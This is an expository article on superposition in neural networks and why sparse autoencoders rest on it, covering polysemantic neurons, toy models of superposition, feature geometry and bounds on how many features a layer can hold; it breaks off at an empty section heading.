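# Superposition as the premise of sparse autoencoder interpretability: the evidence and the alternatives

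## What superposition is and why sparse autoencoders rest on it

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by giving those properties overlapping directions. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how trained networks work by breaking their internal computation into parts. The usual argument for sparse autoencoders, a tool for listing what a language model represents, starts from this hypothesis.

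### Polysemantic neurons

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer turns an input (such as an image or a word in its context) into a list of m numbers. This list is the layer's activation, written h, and is a point in an m-dimensional space. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers. The most common such function in this literature is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, a researcher could describe the network by listing what each neuron responds to.

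Some neurons do behave like this, such as those in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves and little else. But the same network has a neuron that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment that gives a rough idea of how few neurons have a simple description. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2 per cent, captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity. However, a neuron can also fail this test because GPT-4 explained it badly or because it follows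 no pattern at all.

### Features and their directions

If neurons are the wrong units, the usual replacement is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that set the terms of the debate. The first, any function of the input, is too broad, since "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". The second, only properties that people understand, would exclude any others the network might have discovered. They settled, with some reluctance, on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular.

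The linear representation hypothesis says how features appear in an activation. Each feature i has a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a feature direction wᵢ, a fixed vector in the activation space. The activation is the sum

h = Σ fᵢwᵢ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ,

where n is the number of features. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word embeddings, the vectors by which language models represent words: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as it should if gender and royalty each have a direction. The hypothesis concerns only the step from feature values to activation. Working out whether a text is in French may take any amount of nonlinear computation.

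Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect networks to store features as directions. A layer is mostly a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature has a direction, but not if it is stored in a more complicated way. This argument shows only that directions are convenient, so it leaves room for exceptions. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the weak claim that some concepts have directions from the strong claim that all of them do, and note reported counterexamples to the strong claim.

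### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer with m dimensions represents more than m features as directions, some of those directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

Overlap has a price. Suppose that all directions have length 1 and that a later layer reads feature i by taking the dot product of the activation with wᵢ. It obtains

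wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σⱼ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), with j running over the other features.

The sum on the right is interference. For example, three features can be placed in two dimensions with directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. When only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, so the two absent features appear to have negative values.

In a high-dimensional space, overlap between feature directions can cause little error. The number of directions that are almost perpendicular, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so each overlap can be small. If features are also sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, few of these small errors occur at once, and a nonlinear function such as the ReLU can remove what remains. The condition n > m doesn't define what it means to "represent" a feature, so Shi and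 colleagues adopt a two-part definition: the directions overlap, and a single readout (a map from the activation back to feature values) recovers every feature to within a stated error. A network that packed a thousand directions into ten dimensions but could recover none of the values would fail the second part.

### Why polysemantic neurons do not prove it

A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so the features cannot each have their own neuron, and some neurons must be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, as a two-dimensional example shows.

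Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features with values f₁ and f₂. If the feature directions are w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), each neuron's output equals one feature value. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (−1, 1)/√2, the first neuron's output becomes (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second's becomes (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the features are not in superposition, because w₁·w₂ is still zero and a readout along w₁ or w₂ returns exactly f₁ or f₂, without interference. The same construction works in any larger number of dimensions.

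Polysemanticity is more worrying in some layers than in others. In word embeddings, or in the residual stream (the running sum that a transformer's layers read from and add to), no function acts on the coordinates one at a time. One can rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with coordinates. A layer of ReLU neurons is different because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation changes what the layer computes. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to align with neurons, so polysemanticity there is better evidence that the layer has too few neurons for its features.

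Polysemantic neurons are still not conclusive evidence of superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a small ReLU network that learns to multiply two numbers x and y. A natural solution is to approximate (x + y)² and (x − y)² and take the difference. The neurons then respond to both inputs, even though the problem has only two features and the network has room for both. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D each predict a different next word, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If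 it fires for A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training on the standard objective for language models therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a real network. The essay that lists the alternatives includes a guess that superposition causes a substantial fraction of it.

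### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition does occur, a method for finding features has to produce more directions than the activation has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, separate from the one under study, that tries to do this. Researchers collect a great many activations h from one layer and train the autoencoder to rebuild each of them by way of a wider layer:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

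ĥ = Dz + c

The first line turns the m numbers of the activation into N numbers, z₁ to z_N, called latents. The second multiplies each latent by a column of the matrix D, a direction of length 1 in the original space, and adds the results to a constant c. The columns of D are the dictionary, and the dictionary is overcomplete if N is greater than m. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to make the following loss small on average:

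L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, known as an L1 penalty, penalises active latents, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to the first. Later designs control sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only a fixed number of the largest latents, but have the same structure.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the terms of h = Σ fᵢwᵢ, so each column of D should be a feature direction and each latent a feature value. But the researcher chooses the number of latents, N, without knowing the number of features, n. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same layer of 512 neurons. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, because nothing in the training objective guarantees that it is one.

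Older methods cannot find enough directions when there are more features than dimensions (n > m). Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, and m dimensions hold at most m of these. Independent component analysis doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular, but in its conventional form it also returns at most m. Either method must therefore leave features out or blend several into one component. Finding features one at a time and subtracting each before looking for the next doesn't work either. In the example of three directions at 120 degrees, removing everything that lies along w₁ leaves the other two shorter and pointing in opposite directions.

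With more directions than dimensions, the same activation has infinitely many decompositions, and the sparsity penalty is there to choose between them. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so the feature values (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) produce the same activation and have the same reconstruction error. The L1 penalty favors the first set because it is 1 for that set and 4 for the second. That choice is right if the network was representing one feature rather than three, and the method depends on this assumption.

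### From hypothesis to method

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders comes from sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field used in 1996 to model data as sparse combinations of elements from a learned dictionary. Neuroscientists mostly think of biological neurons as sparsely coding the outside world, whereas interpretability researchers apply sparse coding to the activity of artificial neurons to find the features behind it.

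Arora and others made the earliest mention of superposition in artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues know of. They proposed that the embedding of a word with several meanings is a sum of vectors for the separate meanings, and used sparse coding to recover those vectors. In 2016 Goh extended the idea beyond words in *Decoding The Thought Vector*. He assumed that the internal vectors of a network trained on photographs of faces had sparse structure, and fitted a dictionary to them with a standard algorithm. He did the same for a system that captions images, according to *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018), which applied the approach to sentences. Meanwhile, researchers who studied single neurons in vision models, including Chris Olah, were finding polysemantic neurons. They supposed that the combined activity of other neurons resolves the ambiguity,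 and this idea became the superposition hypothesis in its present form.

*Toy Models of Superposition* provided the first networks in which anyone could check the hypothesis. They were small networks trained on artificial data with known features, and the paper showed that superposition can arise in them. It also set out three strategies for dealing with superposition: train models that have none, find an overcomplete set of directions in an ordinary model after training, or change the model just enough to make that search easier. The paper presented the search as difficult. Nobody would know how many features to look for, and for a large language model the computation might involve factoring a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of words into a dictionary a thousand times wider than the layer.

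Researchers still chose to search for features in trained models, partly because the alternative, changing the architecture, failed. The one-neuron calculation above, and the experiments behind it, persuaded Bricken and colleagues that no change of architecture would make a language model's neurons monosemantic. They also tried classical dictionary-learning algorithms, but gave them up because sparse autoencoders scale to far larger datasets and because the classical algorithms might be too powerful. Those algorithms solve an optimisation problem afresh for each activation, so they could recover features that the network cannot read with only a linear map and a simple nonlinearity at each layer. An autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as the layer it is used to study. This is a sensible precaution, though Shi and colleagues describe a later version of the argument as still untested.

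In one of the first trials, in 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture built a dataset of artificial activations from known features. It reported in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that a single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover those features. Conjecture had expected to need a more elaborate method. Researchers moved to language models the next year. One early report, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, compared learned dictionaries with neurons, random directions, principal components and independent components, scoring each by how well a short description of a direction predicted its activity. In October 2023 *Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method extensively to a single-layer language model, using 8 billion activations.

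Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that the word "feature" has changed its meaning. In the toy models, a feature is something the experimenters put into the data, while in work on sparse autoencoders it is often a direction that the autoencoder returned. Treating the two as the same assumes that the method works.

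### Five assumptions

The case for interpreting a network with a sparse autoencoder therefore depends on several claims that need different kinds of evidence, and only the second is superposition.

1. **Activations are sums of feature directions.** This is the linear representation hypothesis in its strong form, applied to everything of interest in the layer. A quantity that the network represents along a curve, or in some other nonlinear code, would break it.

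2. **Features outnumber dimensions.** If n were no larger than m, the argument for an overcomplete dictionary from lack of room would fall away, and a suitable change of coordinates might be enough.

3. **Few features are active at once.** Sparsity keeps interference tolerable for the network, and it is also what lets an outside observer choose among the many decompositions of an activation. Elhage and colleagues find it plausible for language models because so much of what these models know is rarely relevant: they guess that their own names come up in fewer than one in a million words of text.

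4. **A sparse fit to activations finds the true directions.** This is a claim about the method and the data, and it can be false of a network for which the first three are true. A dictionary may rebuild activations accurately from few latents and still divide them up differently from the network.

5. **The network uses those directions.** A property can be readable from an activation while nothing later in the network depends on it. To show use, a researcher has to intervene, by changing a feature's value and observing whether the output changes as predicted.

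The second assumption has a clear meaning only if the first holds, at least for the features being counted, because only features with directions can be too many for the available dimensions. The other assumptions are less closely connected, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another. An autoencoder with N latents returns N directions whatever the layer contains, so the width of the dictionary does not measure n.

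## What the toy models of superposition showed and what they assumed

Superposition is hard to confirm in a trained language model because nobody has an independent list of the model's features. Elhage and colleagues knew the features of their toy networks in advance, so they could observe the conditions under which ordinary training produces superposition.

### The reconstruction experiment

Each input is a list x of n feature values, x₁ to xₙ. A value is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

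h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the feature direction wᵢ, so the first line is the same sum of feature directions as before, with xᵢ in place of fᵢ. The second line reads each feature along its own direction, adds a constant bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is wᵢ·wⱼ, so this matrix contains all the overlaps between feature directions.

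Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The experimenters choose the numbers Iᵢ, called importances, to reflect that some features matter more than others to a network's task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is valuable to an image classifier that has to tell many breeds of dog apart.

The control is the same network without the final ReLU. This network is linear, so it can do no better than principal component analysis. If the two networks learn different weights, the ReLU must be the reason.

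### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case that can be worked out by hand has two equally important features and a single dimension, so h is one number. The network can store only the first feature, or it can store both.

If the model drops the second feature, its best prediction for that feature is always the mean, p/2. The expected squared error is then the feature's variance, which is p/3 − p²/4 because the mean of x² is p/3. The first feature adds no error.

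The network can store both features by giving them opposite directions, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, with no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which match the inputs. The ReLU removes the interference of −0.8 on the second feature. Recovery is also exact when only the second feature is active.

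Errors occur only when both features are active. Suppose x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3. Then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. No other readout could reliably recover the features, because the input (0.5, 0) also gives h = 0.5. In general, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. For two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller averages 1/6, so the two squared errors sum to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

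Sharing the dimension is therefore better when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p is below 4/7.

| p | Cost of dropping one feature | Cost of storing both as opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Without the ReLU, each feature would appear in full, with its sign reversed, in the model's reconstruction of the other. Even with the best biases, sharing a dimension would then give twice the loss of dropping one feature, whatever the value of p.

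Shi and colleagues analyze a version in which each feature is either on, with probability p, or off. A ReLU readout accounts for a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which approaches 1 as the features become rarer, while the best linear readout accounts for exactly half at every p. A researcher who tested such a layer with only a linear readout would therefore underestimate how much information it holds about the features.

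The threshold of 4/7 comes from comparing two configurations chosen by hand, but a trained network can settle on others. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found a configuration that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When features are dense and both matter, the two directions can be nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each, so that the network outputs the average of the two features for both. In the example above, this gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature, so the threshold stays the same. But McGrath also found that the best weights can shift gradually as sparsity changes, so a trained network need not switch at exactly 4/7.

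### Larger networks

Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a network with five features of different importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. When each feature was active with probability 0.2, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At probability 0.1, it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

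The pentagon is more complicated because some of its overlaps are positive. When one feature is active with value 1 and all directions have length 1, the readings of the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero but keeps the two of 0.31. Training makes the biases slightly negative, which reduces these small positive readings, and lengthens the directions a little to compensate.

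The next networks had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear control always kept the five most important features. The ReLU network did the same on dense data, but as the features became sparser it also stored less important ones in overlapping directions. The overlap began among the less important features and reached the most important ones last. At the highest sparsity, no feature had a dimension to itself. A run with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave essentially the same results.

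The loss shows why sparsity has this effect. For the linear network it is approximately

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises with every overlap, positive or negative. For the ReLU network, consider an input on which a single feature is active with value 1. The second term becomes

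Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

so a negative overlap is free, and a negative bias can make a small positive one free too. These savings are reliable only while one feature is active at a time, because with several active the errors can add up. With five features and p = 0.1, about 33 per cent of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 8 per cent have more. As p falls further, inputs with several active features hardly affect the average loss.

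Elhage and colleagues returned to two features in one dimension to find where the change happens. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and p from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The map has three regions, in which the network stores only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The boundaries are mostly sharp, and Elhage and colleagues compare them to phase changes in physics. Each configuration has its own loss formula, and the best configuration changes abruptly where two formulas cross. Three features in two dimensions gave a similar map.

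Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results, so these networks almost certainly behave as described. The Redwood group also found that the map looked quite different with other activation functions, so the conditions for superposition depend on the architecture as well as the data.

### Fractions of a dimension

Another experiment removed the differences between features. It used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured how much room each feature received. The measure is feature dimensionality:

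Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has Dᵢ = 1, and one that the network ignores has Dᵢ = 0. The denominator is 1 + 1 for an opposite pair, so each feature has half a dimension. It is 1 + ¼ + ¼ for three directions 120 degrees apart, so each feature has 2/3 of a dimension.

As features became sparser, the values of Dᵢ clustered at a few fractions rather than falling smoothly. Each fraction corresponds to a regular arrangement of directions.

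| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Opposite pairs persisted over a wide range of sparsity. The network divided the stored features into small groups perpendicular to one another, rather than spreading its 30 dimensions evenly over all of them. Each feature therefore interfered only with the few others in its group, which limited how many errors could add up on one input.

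*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) assigns each feature a capacity between 0 and 1, and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In the models it studies, many features end up with either no capacity or a full dimension, depending on their importance. A network with too few dimensions can therefore leave out the less useful features rather than make every feature share.

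The regular shapes are the least likely part of the results to carry over to language models. Elhage and colleagues say the shapes seem "too elegant to be true" and may be partly peculiar to the toy model. They depend on the features being alike. In a network with five features, two dimensions and p = 0.05, making one feature rarer distorted the pentagon that the features had formed. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the other four formed two opposite pairs and the network no longer represented the rare one.

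### Features that occur together

The features so far were independent, but real features are often correlated. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. In a first attempt to model such correlations, Elhage and colleagues linked features into sets whose members were always active together, though with unrelated values. The network gave the members of a set perpendicular directions when it could. With two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, nearly all of the overlap was between the sets. This makes sense because overlap does harm mainly when the overlapping features are active together. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions, which prevents the error from the worked example.

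When the network had too few dimensions for perpendicular directions, features that occurred together lay side by side. With three linked pairs in two dimensions, the network kept all six directions apart for p up to about 0.05. As p rose further, one pair after another merged into a single direction that represented only the sum of the two features. Any method for finding features in such a network could recover at most one direction for each merged pair.

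Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial correlations with those of real text. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each input records which of these words occur in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network has the same form as the 2022 toy model.

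The main finding is that interference can help. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the network represents both in a single dimension with weight 1/√2. It then reconstructs the first feature as ½x₁ + ½x₂, which equals x₁, so half of the correct value comes from interference. The effect is weaker for real words, which are not perfectly correlated. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members poorly when each was the only word in the input, and much better in real passages, where related words contributed. Context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the held-out passages that contained "Beatles". The network still used the ReLU and a negative bias to suppress "Beatles" when related words appeared without it.

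This arrangement produces shapes unlike those found in 2022. Words with related meanings form clusters, and the directions for the months form a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. Researchers have found similar structures in language models. The clusters and the circle are most pronounced when the layer is narrow or when training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours them because storing n features as nearly independent directions of length about 1 requires a total squared length of about n, while using the correlations can reduce this to about m. With enough dimensions, the months became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared, consistent with the earlier finding that correlated features take perpendicular directions when there is room.

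These results complicate the argument from lack of room. If 10,000 features vary in only m independent ways, a layer with m dimensions can hold them all without loss, and a linear readout can recover every one, even though the features outnumber the dimensions and their directions overlap. Real text only partly fits this case. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout could account for at least half the variance of only the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear readout. So superposition that requires filtering is still common with realistic correlations, at least by this lenient standard. Prieto and colleagues say they cannot yet predict in general which mechanism will dominate.

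### What the experimenters put in

The 2022 experiment tests only the second of the five assumptions behind sparse autoencoders, that features outnumber dimensions, and tests it only partly. The network can only represent features as directions, because h = Wx makes every activation a weighted sum of feature directions. The experimenters set the sparsity themselves and could read the feature directions from the columns of W instead of searching for them. They also did not have to ask whether the network uses its features, because it is trained to output the value of each one.

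The experiment did not fix how many of the n available features the network would store. The network could have stored only the top m, as the linear control did, but it stored more when the features were sparse. The result therefore shows that training can produce superposition if a network has more useful features available than dimensions, the features are sparse, and the loss rewards keeping them. Prieto and colleagues relaxed the assumption that features are independent but kept the other assumptions, including that the list of features is fixed in advance.

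How far a language model meets these conditions is an empirical matter, because nobody sets p or Iᵢ for such a model. Elhage and colleagues list estimating them among their open questions, along with finding a statistical test for superposition. The task also differs, since a language model has to predict the next word and can discard any feature that doesn't help with that, whereas the toy network must return its whole input. In one of their experiments the network computes absolute values instead of copying, which is somewhat closer to real computation. Even so, they concede in their summary of results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

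### Polysemantic neurons as supporting evidence

Elhage and colleagues relied on polysemantic neurons to connect their results with real networks. The hidden layer in the experiments above has no privileged basis, so they added a ReLU to it and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. For p above about 0.5, each neuron represented one feature. As p fell, more neurons responded to several features, and below about 0.04 each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

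Elhage and colleagues compared the toy models with observations of real networks and called this comparison "our best validation". Both kinds of network have polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as neurons with one clear meaning. In the image classifier InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, which probably detect rarer things. Neurons in the first MLP layer of a transformer are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because they distinguish rare cases, such as "die" in English from "die" in German. But Elhage and colleagues cautioned, "This doesn't mean that everything about our toy model reflects real neural networks." They expected superposition itself to generalise but were much less certain about the geometry.

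The toy models are consistent with real networks, but all of the evidence concerns polysemantic neurons, which have other possible causes. The trend in InceptionV1 is the most specific observation, and it supports superposition only if features become sparser with depth, which Elhage and colleagues offer as a natural explanation but did not measure.

Another toy model shows that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) trained a network much like the one from 2022, but with at least as many neurons as features and an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. The penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate, while the benefit of representing a feature makes each weight grow in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each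 feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one that had the largest weight for it at the start.

Two features can by chance have their largest starting weight on the same neuron, with probability 1/m for m neurons. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the interference is negative and the output ReLU removes it, so training doesn't separate them. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). That is 64 for 256 features and 256 neurons, and still 4 with 4,096 neurons. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found roughly the predicted numbers.

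The two features on such a neuron have opposite directions, as in the worked example. They overlap, and a ReLU readout recovers both, so they satisfy both parts of the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, even though the layer has no more features than dimensions. Overlapping directions therefore do not show that a layer has more features than dimensions, and neither do polysemantic neurons. Showing that requires counting the recoverable features and comparing the count with m, as Shi and colleagues do with a separate measure.

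This effect depends on the training inputs containing one feature at a time. If the two features on a neuron were sometimes active together, the network would make errors on those inputs, and training would tend to move one of them to a free neuron. Unrelated features rarely coincide in real text, so the condition is plausible, but the example doesn't show how common the effect is in language models. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents it as an addition to the usual explanation, not a replacement, and identifies noise in the neurons as another possible trigger. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) mentions a related proposal that noise during training, such as randomly switching neurons off, leads to redundant representations and so to polysemantic neurons.

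How a network is initialized affects how many of its neurons are polysemantic, even when it has fewer neurons than features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks whose neurons each represented one feature did better than polysemantic ones when neurons outnumbered features, and worse when features far outnumbered neurons. But when training started from negative biases, a large share of the neurons each came to represent a single feature while there were still fewer neurons than features, and the loss did not increase. The proportion of polysemantic neurons is therefore a poor measure of how many features a network has had to represent.

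## How many features a layer can hold and when they can be found again

The toy networks had known features and at most a few hundred dimensions. We can learn more about layers of realistic size from mathematics, but we have to treat three questions separately, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The first is whether many nearly perpendicular directions fit into m dimensions. The second is whether someone who knows the directions can recover the feature values from an activation. The third is whether someone who doesn't know the directions can find them from activations alone.

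The examples below use a layer with m = 4,096 dimensions and n = 1,000,000 features, of which k are active at once. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured n or k for a language model.

### Fitting the directions

Choosing directions at random works surprisingly well. Suppose each coordinate of each direction is +1/√m or −1/√m, decided by a coin toss. Every direction then has length 1, and the dot product of two directions is an average of m random signs. Its typical size is 1/√m, or 0.016 in the example. The probability that it exceeds some limit μ, in either direction, is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2), by a standard inequality for averages. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds the limit is at most n² exp(−mμ²/2). Whenever this is below 1, a set of n directions with no overlap above μ must exist. That is the case if

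n < exp(mμ²/4).

The number of directions therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula guarantees 28,000 directions with overlaps of at most 0.1, about 2.5 million at 0.12 and 10 billion at 0.15. Doubling the number of dimensions squares each of these numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 theorem about compressing a set of points while nearly preserving the distances between them, leads to the same conclusion.

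There is also a limit on how small the overlaps can be. The dot products of all pairs of directions form the n-by-n matrix WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, but at most m of them are non-zero. Their squares add up to at least n²/m, with equality when the m eigenvalues are all the same. The sum of squared eigenvalues is also the sum of all squared entries, so subtracting the diagonal gives a minimum total squared overlap of n(n − m)/m. Averaging over the pairs gives the Welch bound:

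largest overlap ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

In the example, this is 0.0156, almost exactly the typical overlap of random directions. A better arrangement could therefore reduce the overlap of the worst pairs, but could hardly reduce the average.

Small overlaps between pairs don't guarantee that a layer can store combinations of features. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with the three directions at 120 degrees, which are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. If all three features are active with equal values, the activation is zero, just as it is when none is active, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs. Recovery depends on which combinations of features can occur, and above all on how many features are active at once.

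### Reading features with one linear map

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that the term "linear representation hypothesis" often covers. The first is that the activation is a sum of feature directions. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature has a fixed readout direction rᵢ whose dot product with the activation is within ε of the feature's value. The argument that directions are convenient for the next layer depends on the second claim, because a neuron begins by taking such a dot product.

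Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for linear readouts to work on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. A simple design reads each feature along its own direction and keeps all overlaps below ε/k. Each active feature then adds less than ε/k of interference, so the total stays below ε. By the packing formula, a width of

m = 4k² ln(n)/ε²

is enough. Take ε = 0.5, which allows a threshold of 0.5 to tell whether a feature with value 0 or 1 is active. With a million features, the formula gives 88,000 dimensions for k = 20 and 553,000 for k = 50. The same formula guarantees success in a layer of 4,096 dimensions only up to k = 4.

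Features can be linearly readable without having nearly perpendicular directions, because a readout direction need not match the feature direction. For example, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1) overlap strongly, but r₁ = (1, −1) and r₂ = (0, 1) read both features exactly. Garg and colleagues construct large sets in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and each is nearly perpendicular to its own readout direction. They start with nearly perpendicular directions, then add one long vector to every feature direction and a different one to every readout direction, choosing the two vectors so that they barely affect the readings. The encoder and decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder can therefore legitimately differ.

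But this freedom does not remove the dependence on k². The main theorem of the paper is that any linear readout needs a width of at least order

(k²/log k) log(n/k).

In the proof, the dot products rᵢ·wⱼ form a matrix of rank at most m with diagonal entries close to 1. The off-diagonal entries can all be very small only if m is large. If m is too small, some readout must have dot products above ε/k in absolute value with at least 2k other features. At least k of these dot products have the same sign, so an input on which exactly k of the corresponding features are active produces an error above ε. The theorem assumes that n is large enough relative to k and ε, and it leaves the constant unspecified, so it describes how the width grows but gives no exact minimum for a particular layer.

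### Using sparsity to read them

A linear readout applies the same weights to every input and does not use the fact that few features are active, whereas sparse optimisation does. The standard version, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation. Results from compressed sensing, a field of signal processing that took shape around 2006, guarantee that for suitable directions a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover every k-sparse list exactly. In the example, k ln(n/k) is 216 for k = 20 and 495 for k = 50, and the required width is this number times a constant that the theorem does not specify. If the constant were 8 or less, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for 50 active features.

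"Suitable" usually means that the matrix W nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse list of feature values, a condition known as restricted isometry. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability, but a trained network's directions may not, and a researcher can't check without knowing them.

Elhage and colleagues used this theory to limit how much superposition their toy models could have. The toy readout is weaker than a general algorithm for sparse recovery, so it needs at least as many dimensions. If each of n features is active with probability p, about pn features are active at once, and the required width is of order np log(1/p). For a fixed p, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the width m. The exponential growth in the packing argument requires k, the number of features active per input, to stay fixed while n increases.

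### Where a ReLU readout falls

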